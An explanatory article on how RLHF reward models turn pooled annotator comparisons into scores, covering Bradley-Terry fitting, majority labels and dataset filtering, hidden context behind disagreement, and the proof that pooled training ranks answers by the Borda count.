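# How pooled preference data hides contested questions from reward models

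## How choices between answers become a reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write down a rule for success. No formula measures whether a poem is good, for example, but most people can read two poems and say which one they prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data, which are records of which of two answers to a prompt a person preferred, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. By 2026 it is one stage in a longer process that also includes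 training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but it is still the main method for tasks without such answers.

Annotators, the people who supply the judgements, often disagree. Sometimes this is because they rushed or misread the prompt. Other times the question is contested, meaning that informed people hold stable, opposed judgements on it because they weigh values differently. In either case, the reward model gives each answer a single score, and how much of the disagreement that score reflects depends on the steps between the judgements and the score.

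### What annotators see and what the data keep

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes early work behind Anthropic's assistant Claude. Paid crowdworkers chatted with a model about whatever they liked and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two possible replies. For a separate dataset on harm, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

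OpenAI used rankings to train InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs, so four answers gave 6 comparisons and nine gave 36. The chip maker Nvidia used graded choices. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues offered six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", plus one for pairs in which neither answer was valid. They deliberately left out "equally good" to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice.

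Annotators therefore often report how strongly they prefer an answer, but little of this information reaches the reward model. The Anthropic researchers discarded comparisons in which the worker had marked the weakest available preference, and weighted all the others equally. Lambert describes reducing each comparison to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer as the most common practice. Meta used the strength of preference in training Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

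Developers also leave out the annotators' identities when they combine everyone's choices, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Distributional Preference Learning*. An annotator's identity is therefore one kind of "hidden context", meaning something that affects the judgement but isn't given to the reward model as input.

In an invented example, 100 annotators compare two answers to the question of whether a terminally ill adult should be able to get a doctor's help to die. Both answers are accurate and well written. The first leans towards yes, because people should be allowed to decide about their own deaths, and the second leans towards no, because frail patients may come under pressure. Fifty-five annotators prefer the first answer and 45 the second, so the first answer's vote share is 0.55. After pooling, the data consists of 100 rows that record these preferences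 with no link to a person or a reason.

If a reward model's scores don't distinguish this question from a settled one, the assistant may give millions of users one side's view as though it were the better reply. Its developers would get no warning, because the score doesn't show that the assistant might do better to present both positions.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. It takes in a prompt and one answer and returns a score, r. No annotator ever supplied such a score; they only compared answers. To get from comparisons to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a hidden positive strength, and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If we write each strength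 as e raised to the score, this becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m), which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the reward margin. People often read this margin as the strength of the preference. A margin of 0 means even odds, a margin of 1 means a 73% chance that an annotator prefers A, and a margin of 3 means a 95% chance.

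The absolute level of the scores is arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions, and Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *HelpSteer2* that the constant can even differ between prompts. Comparing the score of an answer about assisted dying with the score of an answer about soup is therefore meaningless.

The formula also assumes that people's choices are noisy readings of one shared scale. Under that assumption, a vote of 55 to 45 means that the two answers are about equally good and that any annotator might choose either one. Two camps with firm, opposite views could produce the same vote, but the formula has no separate term for them.

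Fitting the model means finding scores that make the recorded choices likely. For each record, the training procedure computes a loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the records. Developers usually train on the data only once, because a second pass tends to make the model memorise individual comparisons.

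### The margin for a divided pair

What margin does this procedure favour when annotators split? Take one pair alone and suppose that the model can give it any margin m it likes. If a share p of the annotators prefer the first answer, the average loss over their votes is:

L(m) = −p ln σ(m) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(m))

The slope of this curve is σ(m) − p. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(m) = p, that is, where the predicted chance of preferring the first answer equals the vote share. Solving for the margin gives:

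m = ln(p / (1 − p))

The best margin is the log-odds of the vote share. A split of 80 to 20 gives ln 4, or about 1.39. The assisted-dying pair gives ln(55/45), or about 0.20. A unanimous vote has no best margin, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

Some evidence suggests that real reward models behave roughly like this. The Anthropic researchers checked how often workers had picked the answer their model scored higher, for each size of gap between the two scores. For a model trained only on helpfulness data, the results lay very close to the logistic curve. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident.

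That is reassuring about margins on average, but it proves less about any particular pair. Among pairs with a margin of 1.39, the higher-scored answer should win 80% of the votes, but this could happen if every pair split 80 to 20 or if four-fifths of the pairs were unanimous for the higher-scored answer and the rest unanimous against it. The calculation above also allows each margin to be tuned separately, which a real reward model cannot do because it scores every pair with the same parameters.

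### Several votes on one pair

Often only one person votes on a pair of answers, so there is no split to record. The InstructGPT researchers had a single contractor label most of their comparisons, to save money. Their contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, so a second contractor would have reversed roughly one choice in four. The researchers acknowledge that repeated labelling could have shown where the contractors disagreed. With one vote per pair, disagreement can show up only across many similar questions that happen to go to different people.

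When a pair has several votes, developers can either keep every vote as a separate training record or keep only the majority label, a single record of which answer most annotators chose. If they keep every vote, the assisted-dying pair contributes 55 records in one direction and 45 in the other, and its best-fitting margin is 0.20. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the majority vote standard practice and train reward models both ways to compare the results.

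| Votes for first and second answer | Best margin with every vote kept | Record with a majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 0.20 | first answer preferred |
| 80–20 | 1.39 | first answer preferred |
| 99–1 | 4.60 | first answer preferred |

The majority label erases the difference between these rows. It leaves each pair with one record, so the pair counts as unanimous and its loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Only the short training run and the other pairs can limit the margin.

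Real panels are also much smaller than 100. If three annotators are drawn at random from a population that splits 55 to 45, all three will agree about 26% of the time, and the pair will look settled. In about 43% of all such panels, the majority will choose the answer that only 45% of the population prefers.

### Pairs that disappear before release

Some of the most divided pairs never reach a reward model. For HelpSteer2, a public Nvidia dataset of about 10,000 prompts with two answers each, Wang and colleagues had at least three annotators rate every answer. If the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points on a five-point scale, two more annotators rated the answer. The team then kept the three ratings that agreed most and removed the sample if those still differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. Across all stages of quality control, the team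 and its contractor excluded about half of all annotations.

The companion dataset of direct comparisons went through a similar filter. On its scale, −3 means that the first answer is much better and +3 means that the second is. Given votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3, Wang and colleagues would keep the three most similar, −1, 2 and 3, then drop the pair because those votes span four points. They also left out of training the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero, such as one with votes of −1, −1 and 1, even though two of its three annotators preferred the first answer. Agreement between annotators, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 in the raw votes to 0.878 in the filtered ones.

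If everyone felt strongly about the assisted-dying question and voted −3 or +3, the effect of these rules would depend on the number of annotators. If three annotators split two to one, their votes would be six points apart and the pair would be dropped from the dataset. If five split three to two, the three most similar votes would be the majority's, so the pair would stay in the dataset as a unanimous, maximum-strength preference.

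The case for filtering is that many disagreements are mistakes, which make poor training data. The results give it some support. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a standard test, while the same base model trained on Anthropic's much larger and less filtered data scored 73.9%. But the two datasets also differ in other ways, including the quality of their answers. And every item in RewardBench has one designated right choice, so recognising that people are divided over a pair does not raise a reward model's score. The HelpSteer2 team acknowledged that differences between annotators can stem from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences".

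Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the same two-point limit in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a newer collection that ended up with over 40,000 samples. They reasoned that a wider spread suggests a task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. They published the pairs that averaged out to zero, but did not train on them. These choices matter beyond Nvidia because the HelpSteer series is, according to Lambert, the largest recent release of human preference data for language models. For HelpSteer2, at least, the lost information is now available, because Zhang and colleagues have since published the individual annotations, including those for the high-disagreement samples.

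### How the score trains an assistant

With a reward model in hand, developers no longer need an annotator for every answer. In reinforcement learning, the assistant receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this process finds odd text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, and maximise:

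average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets its weight. If the optimisation reaches its optimum, the odds of giving one answer over another equal the starting odds multiplied by e^(m/β), where m is the first answer's reward minus the second's.

Small margins can therefore have large effects. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer on assisted dying, and the margin is 0.20, the value that reflects the vote, then with β at 1 the trained assistant would give the first answer 55% of the time, matching the vote. With β at 0.1, it would give that answer 88% of the time. Developers choose β to keep training stable and answers good, and have no particular reason to pick the value that would reproduce the vote. Stanford's textbook chapter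 *Aggregation* explains that direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on the same Bradley-Terry formula.

A simpler method is to have the model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Anthropic's researchers did this for some of the replies they showed to crowdworkers, most often choosing among 16. In rejection sampling, as Lambert uses the term, developers also train the assistant on the highest-scoring answers, typically picking from 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt. The size of the margin doesn't matter in either case, because only the order of the scores counts. If each attempt is equally likely to resemble the first or the second answer on assisted dying, and those resembling the first always score higher, then the second kind wins only when all 16 attempts are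 of that kind. The chance of that is 1 in 65,536, whether 55 or 99 of 100 annotators preferred the first answer.

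## Hidden context and the reasons annotators disagree

### A formal definition

Siththaranjan and colleagues write the value of an answer to an annotator as u(a, z). Here a is the answer, which the reward model sees, and z is the hidden context, which it doesn't. An annotator prefers answer a to answer b if u(a, z) is larger than u(b, z), and picks at random if the two are equal. Since z differs from one judgement to the next, the expected vote share is an average over z:

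P(a preferred to b) = P[u(a, z) > u(b, z)] + ½ P[u(a, z) = u(b, z)]

In the assisted-dying example, z could be whether an annotator cares more about personal choice or about protecting frail patients. If 55% put choice first and 45% put protection first, the vote splits 55 to 45, even though no annotator is unsure.

Only the order of the two values matters in this formula, so the vote also hides how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college and learns from their feedback. Suppose 80% of the students come from high-income families and would slightly rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The other 20% need that information to work out how to afford college. The vote is 80 to 20 against mentioning the grant, so training teaches the assistant to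 mention it less.

Hidden context can enter the data in four ways. First, the annotator may know something that is missing from the reward model's input. A person may prefer different gardening advice in May and in November, for instance, but the data doesn't include the date. Second, the data may mix objectives. When Anthropic's researchers trained one reward model on both their helpfulness and their harmlessness data, its input didn't include which instruction the worker had followed. The same worker could favour a detailed answer about picking locks under one instruction and a refusal under the other, without changing their mind. Third, and most obviously, annotators differ from one another. Fourth, there is noise, which the formula treats as a random error in z that shifts the value an annotator places on each answer.

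Including noise makes hidden context a very broad concept. Suppose everyone agrees that the first answer on assisted dying is better by 0.18 units, but judges each answer with a normally distributed random error whose standard deviation is 1. The vote is again 55 to 45. A dataset can therefore contain hidden context without containing a contested question. Pooled training doesn't distinguish noise from disagreement, because it combines hidden context from every source by the same rule, the Borda count.

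### What makes a question contested

A contested question divides people whose judgements are informed and stable but based on different values. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) connects these disagreements to value pluralism, the view that people can legitimately start from different moral frameworks, and so can disagree without either side being mistaken.

The definition applies to a population and doesn't require everyone to have a firm view. Of the 100 annotators in the assisted-dying example, 30 might firmly prefer the first answer and 20 the second, while the other 50 waver and happen to split evenly, which also gives 55 to 45. The persistent disagreement, which would remain if the same people voted again, comes from the 50 with firm views.

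Several other things can split a vote, and each of them has cases that are hard to tell from a real contest.

Carelessness is the simplest reason for disagreement. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) proposes looking for votes that are unusual for the annotator who cast them, since these are the most likely to be inconsistent. But someone who normally sides with personal freedom might vote for the second answer after nursing a dying parent. That vote is unusual for that annotator but firmly held, so it counts as part of the contest. False beliefs are harder to classify. The word "informed" in the definition excludes a vote that the annotator would change on learning the facts. But nobody can apply that test cleanly when experts dispute the facts, such as how often frail patients come under pressure.

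Some prompts are underspecified, such as "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program), an example from Zhang and colleagues. One answer was a server introducing itself and the other was a command line. One more sentence in the prompt would have made clear which the user wanted. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) discusses a harder case, the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia itself was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. A more precise prompt would produce agreement on what happened in each year, but however it was worded, people could still disagree about which year a Malaysian should call independence.

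Tastes in style can be as stable as moral views. Two well-informed people may disagree for life about bullet points, so their judgements meet every condition except the one about values. Persistent disagreement alone therefore doesn't make a question contested. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) likewise decline to treat all persistent disagreement as meaningful pluralism. But taste can be hard to separate from values. In *GrowLoop* (2026), a panel of experts agreed unanimously on only about half of a set of conversational responses. They differed over length and tone, but also over whether to offer advice. A person who dislikes unrequested advice may simply find it tiresome, or may object because of a value, thinking it disrespectful to someone who is upset.

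If two answers are equally good, annotators have to choose arbitrarily, and many would choose differently the next time. But an annotator who breaks every tie by picking the first answer on the screen looks consistent without preferring either. Swapping the order of the answers would reveal this habit. Someone can also regard both answers to a question about assisted dying as acceptable and still firmly prefer one.

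Annotators may also read the instructions differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may apply their reading consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the difference, but a clearer instruction would resolve it. The word "harmful" is harder to clarify. One annotator calls the first answer on assisted dying harmful because it might encourage a vulnerable person, and another calls the second harmful because it might prolong suffering. Their different readings of "harmful" are a disagreement about values, so a guideline could define the word only by taking a side.

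Finally, some annotators have no opinion and answer because the form requires it. The difficult case is a person who has never thought about assisted dying and forms a judgement on the spot after reading both answers. That judgement reflects real values, but different wording might have changed it. This person isn't yet part of either camp, though they could join one after thinking it over.

### What people disagree about in preference data

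Zhang and colleagues looked for disagreement in two datasets made up mostly of real users' requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators judged each pair, and could declare a tie or call one answer slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including the samples that Nvidia had removed. Its annotators scored each answer separately, so the researchers treated a one-point gap between the two scores as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one.

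*Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?* counts a pair of answers as having "diverging preferences" if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 met this definition.

A single dissenter is enough for a pair to count as a disagreement, so these figures don't mean that annotators were evenly divided on so many pairs. If each of four annotators independently had a 10% chance of choosing the less popular answer, about 34% of pairs would contain votes for both answers. So the 39% rate is compatible with a great deal of agreement, or with a modest amount of random error.

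The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find the causes of disagreement, which they grouped into ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
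| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Claimed inability to do the task | 4% | 4% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. With samples this small, any of the larger percentages could easily be off by ten points.

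Length ranks first in both columns. One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Zhang and colleagues count more than three-quarters of disagreements as influenced by factors such as length, complexity and how annotators read an underspecified prompt. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotators' errors.

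Few of the disagreements are clearly about values, and none of the ten categories is specifically for moral or political views. The closest categories are safety and refusals, which are common in MultiPref but almost absent from HelpSteer2, probably in part because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harm dataset. In one MultiPref pair, a user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejected the idea, and the other began to describe some methods. Even in this case, an annotator might have been judging the morality of the practice or just whether the answer did what the user asked.

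Ordinary preference data is therefore a poor place to look for contested questions in the strict sense. A method that detects diverging preferences in these datasets might mainly find pairs of responses that differ in length or layout, and could still miss disagreement over a question like assisted dying.

Zhang and colleagues inferred why annotators disagreed by reading the pairs, and had no second vote from the same annotators to check whether their preferences lasted. If one answer is six times as long as the other, a split vote could plausibly reflect a difference in taste. But the annotators may also have had no settled taste and might have voted differently a week later.

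### Answers without settled opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues think this second possibility deserves far more attention. Their argument starts from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers to some were only weakly correlated. He concluded that many people had no stable attitude to report. Researchers call such responses non-attitudes. Psychologists later described constructed preferences, which people assemble from whatever considerations come to mind when someone asks. For example, a treatment attracts more support when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when the same treatment is described as having a 10% death rate.

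Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets of ratings to see whether this happens in AI training data. In PRISM, people from 75 countries scored chatbot replies on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100.

Some people in PRISM scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. The researchers examined 44 of these cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors such as not reading the reply, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One annotator gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

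These 44 cases show that such inconsistency exists, but not how common it is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Their broader estimates vary widely. The main analysis of PRISM found large gaps in 20% of pairs of similar items scored by the same person (136 of 683), while a robustness check at the same similarity threshold found them in 55% (24,138 of 43,933).

The cases also give little support to the paper's claim that the problem is common for judgements about values. All 25 non-attitudes involved factual questions or generic exchanges such as greetings. Only four of the 44 cases were value-laden, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences and one as a genuine view. This pattern is partly a result of their method, because they used the label "non-attitude" only for content on which a real preference seemed implausible.

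Wording had a clearer effect in PluriHarms. The researchers picked out three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In one pair, both prompts asked how to increase a nuclear reactor's output while defeating its safety systems, and one annotator rated them 100 and 0. Across the three pairs, the ratings differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of the 281 comparisons, but by more than 30 points in 16.7%. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, so some of the gaps may reflect differences between the prompts that annotators thought mattered.

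According to the paper, filtering out high-inconsistency annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers measured each annotator's inconsistency by dividing how much their ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variation in random groups of their ratings. They then simulated panels of five annotators and compared the majority's verdict on each prompt with and without the filter, using 50 points as the threshold for "harmful". The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average.

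Inconsistency would not be linked to the direction of people's judgements in this way if it were harmless noise. But the measure compares ratings of different prompts on one theme, not repeated ratings of the same prompt, so an annotator who carefully distinguishes mild from severe cases of self-harm could look inconsistent. The average annotator's ratings varied less within themes than in the random groups, which suggests that most ratings had some structure.

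The flips are also hard to interpret. An appendix reports that the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did, but it doesn't explain how these counts relate to 18.6%. Small panels produce some flips whichever annotators they contain. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many to expect, but the paper doesn't report one. The researchers also didn't test whether filtering produces a better reward model, which they describe as an open question.

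Another complication is that both datasets use scores. A person might use a 100-point scale erratically and still choose reliably between two answers side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be a more direct task, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

### More than one acceptable answer

Chua and colleagues changed the question for annotators, asking them whether each response was acceptable and to briefly explain why. They recruited people from several of Malaysia's ethnic groups and regions, and kept usable data from 20. The prompts covered subjects such as religion, language and work, drawn from Malaysian online forums, social media and podcasts. Three AI models each supplied one response per prompt, and participants could accept any number of the three, including none.

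The final dataset covers 107 prompts with three participants each. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority of the participants. The share fell to 21.5% when the researchers required all three participants to accept the responses. On those 85 prompts, a system that kept only the most accepted response would discard at least one other that most participants found acceptable.

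One prompt asked about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted a response that gave pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that balanced moral principle against career obligations. The researchers take such examples as evidence that the discarded responses reflect coherent points of view rather than mistakes.

The 79% figure mostly reflects how willing participants were to accept responses, and isn't enough by itself to show distinct cultural perspectives. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or about 65%. If they had accepted each one at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses accepted by a majority. Their written explanations make it unlikely that they answered at random.

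It also doesn't measure how contested the questions were. In 70% of cases a participant accepted more than one response, which indicates tolerance more than opposition. If the same people had been forced to pick a favourite, some would have picked different ones and appeared to disagree. The format of ordinary preference data can therefore exaggerate conflict as well as hide it.

### Signal or measurement failure?

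For much of the history of machine learning, researchers treated disagreement between annotators as noise around a correct label. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) is an influential statement of the opposite view. It uses the term "variation" rather than "disagreement" because the latter implies that only one view can be right. It assumes that annotators usually give their best judgement, and that they differ because the material is ambiguous, they are uncertain, they really disagree, or several options are correct. Zhang and colleagues and Chua and colleagues build on this tradition.

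*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) offers some support from a study in which native Arabic speakers rated AI responses for cultural appropriateness. Each of the 50 most disputed responses received both the lowest and highest possible ratings, but the researchers had picked those 50 for their wide spread, so extreme ratings were likely. More usefully, they recorded how long annotators took and found no implausibly short times, which makes rushing an unlikely explanation for the disagreement. However, annotators can also take their time over a question and have no settled view on it.

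Ghafouri and colleagues object that researchers on this side are deciding how to represent everyone's preferences without first establishing that the responses are preferences. Other research suggests that the worry is reasonable. *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens's (2026) survey of work on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with each other about 27% of the time. The tasks were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if InstructGPT's contractors had contradicted themselves as often, almost all of their disagreement could have been inconsistency.

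Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different causes of inconsistency call for different remedies. A non-attitude should count for little or nothing, a misunderstood instruction needs rewriting, and a genuine difference in values should be preserved. Developers can't tell which remedy to use from a statistical model that treats all three as varying amounts of noise, even if it estimates how reliable each annotator is. This argument seems right, but we can't tell from the paper's data how often each cause occurs.

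Errors average out over thousands of votes if they are unrelated to the answers. But if less consistent annotators are also more lenient about harm, more votes from the same pool won't remove the bias. How serious this is depends on whether the PluriHarms measure captures inconsistency, which is unclear from the data.

Some researchers try to measure the different sources of disagreement. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate the difficulty of an item, lasting differences between annotators, momentary lapses, and the fit between a particular annotator and a particular item. They found evidence of all four in a dataset where annotators judged how one sentence relates to another. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis chosen by AI models. Differences in how generously they scored accounted for 29.1% of the variation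 analysed, their differing reactions to particular items for 22.9%, and residual noise for 32.6%.

How generously an annotator rates overall wouldn't matter in a choice between two answers, because a harsh annotator still has to pick one. The 22.9% is more relevant, since contested questions would appear there as items that some people rate high and others rate low. But differences in taste would appear there too, and three annotators' ratings of emojis are very weak evidence of how large the share would be for moral or political questions.

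The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. People can have a lasting preference about length and no preference between two greetings, and a dataset may contain many comparisons of both kinds. Neither side has shown how much of the disagreement in ordinary preference data reflects stable differences in values. Zhang and colleagues' categories suggest that the share is small, at least for everyday requests.

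Whether collecting more votes would help depends on why annotators disagree. If the 55-to-45 vote on assisted dying came from noisy judgements of answers that differ slightly in quality, a thousand votes would identify the better answer with over 99% reliability. But if it came from two camps with firm views, the extra votes would only measure the size of each camp more precisely.

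## What pooled training computes: the Borda count

When a reward model has only two answers to score, it fits the votes best if the difference between their scores equals the log-odds of the vote share. With three or more answers, it often can't match every vote share at once. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer answer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. Matching the two 60% shares would require equal scores for B and C, but matching the 90% share would require B to score about 2.2 points more than C. Training produces compromise scores that rank the answers by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

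### Borda's rule and the theorem

In a Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. With four candidates, a voter's top choice gets 3 points, the next gets 2, then 1 and 0. Knowing how often voters prefer each candidate to each rival is therefore enough to work out the result without the full rankings.

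Siththaranjan and colleagues accordingly define the Borda count of an answer as its average chance of being preferred:

BC(a) = average over all answers b of P(a preferred to b)

The Borda count here includes a itself among the alternatives, as a tie worth ½, which simplifies the algebra and doesn't change the order. In the example, A's Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3, or 0.57. B's is 0.60 and C's is 0.33, so B comes first even though most annotators prefer A to B.

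A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled data provably scores one answer above another exactly when the first has the higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly from the available answers, and a model that can give any answer any score. It doesn't assume that the Bradley-Terry formula describes how people choose.

The mathematics is much older than RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the equation in 1952.

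### Why the theorem holds

For a single pair, the slope of the loss was the predicted chance of preferring the first answer minus the actual vote share. Changing the score of answer a affects every pair that contains a, so the slope is now a sum, up to a constant factor:

Σ over b of [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a preferred to b)]

At the lowest loss, this sum is zero for every answer. The fitted model therefore gets each answer's average win rate right, but it can be wrong about every individual pair. Solving the equations for A, B and C gives these predictions:

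| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 46% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

A's two percentages add up to 120 in both columns. B's also match, at 130 (40 + 90 and 54 + 76).

An answer with score t has a predicted win rate equal to the average of σ(t − r(b)) over all answers b, and this equals its Borda count. The formula is the same for every answer and always increases with t, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. If some answers never lose, the best scores can be infinite, but a small penalty on large scores keeps them finite, and the theorem still holds.

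In this example the reward model predicts that most annotators prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount. Voting theorists call A a Condorcet winner because it beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select such winners as one of the flaws that RLHF inherits from the Borda count.

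Halpern and colleagues explain that if developers reduce each pair to its majority label before training, the rule changes to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so it would come first. A step that looks like routine data cleaning can therefore determine which answer the assistant learns to give.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how closely trained reward models follow the theorem, using a toy problem in which each alternative is a number between 0 and 1. Everyone values an alternative below 0.8 at its number. An alternative at 0.8 or above is worth twice its number in half of the judgements and zero in the other half, so its average value still equals its number. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count rather than this average. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on the work, Hadfield-Menell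 (2023) showed that the learned scores peak just below 0.8, where the disagreement begins. By the Borda formula, an alternative at 0.9 ranks level with one at 0.4.

Language models are further from the theorem's assumptions because they score every answer with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, for a simple class of reward models, this restriction can make the fitted model score one answer higher even when every annotator prefers the other. The proof doesn't show that such cases are common. Many datasets also contain only two answers per prompt. The Borda count then ranks them by majority, and other answers can influence the scores only through what the model has learned on similar prompts. The theorem is best read as describing the target of pooled training, which real models miss by an unknown amount.

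### How strong preferences lose weight

The Pell Grant example shows the effect on a minority with a lot at stake. Suppose that seeing the information costs the 80% of students from high-income families 1 unit of utility each, and gains the other 20% 10 units each. The average effect of showing it is:

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

On average, then, students are better off if the assistant mentions the grant. But only 20% of them vote for the answer that mentions it, so the pooled reward margin is ln(0.2 / 0.8), or about −1.39. Any gain above 4 units for the low-income students makes the average positive, but the margin would be the same if they gained 2 units or 1,000, because the size of the gain doesn't change the votes.

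That calculation assumes that students always choose the answer they value more. If they instead choose noisily, with probabilities that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, their votes partly reflect how strongly they prefer it. High-income students, who care only slightly, would then pick the grant answer 27% of the time, and its total share would rise to about 42%. Low-income students couldn't raise it further, however much they valued the answer, because they are already certain to vote for it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which 90% of people slightly favour an answer that the other 10% find offensive. The offensive answer wins about 56% of the votes, although its average reward is −0.1 and the alternative's is 0.5.

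Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the pattern with an identity:

BC(a) = average over z of F_z(u(a, z))

F_z(x) is the share of alternatives that a person with hidden context z values below x, counting ties as half. The Borda count therefore converts each person's utility into a percentile before averaging. An answer can't score higher than the top of a person's ranking, however much that person needs it. If a person's utilities follow a bell curve, the conversion is S-shaped and compresses differences at both extremes. The researchers note that this isn't always a fault, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

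Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and average utility rank answers identically if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each answer, provided that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. Ordinary judging errors can meet these conditions, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because opinions vary widely about the answer that mentions the grant and not at all about the other one.

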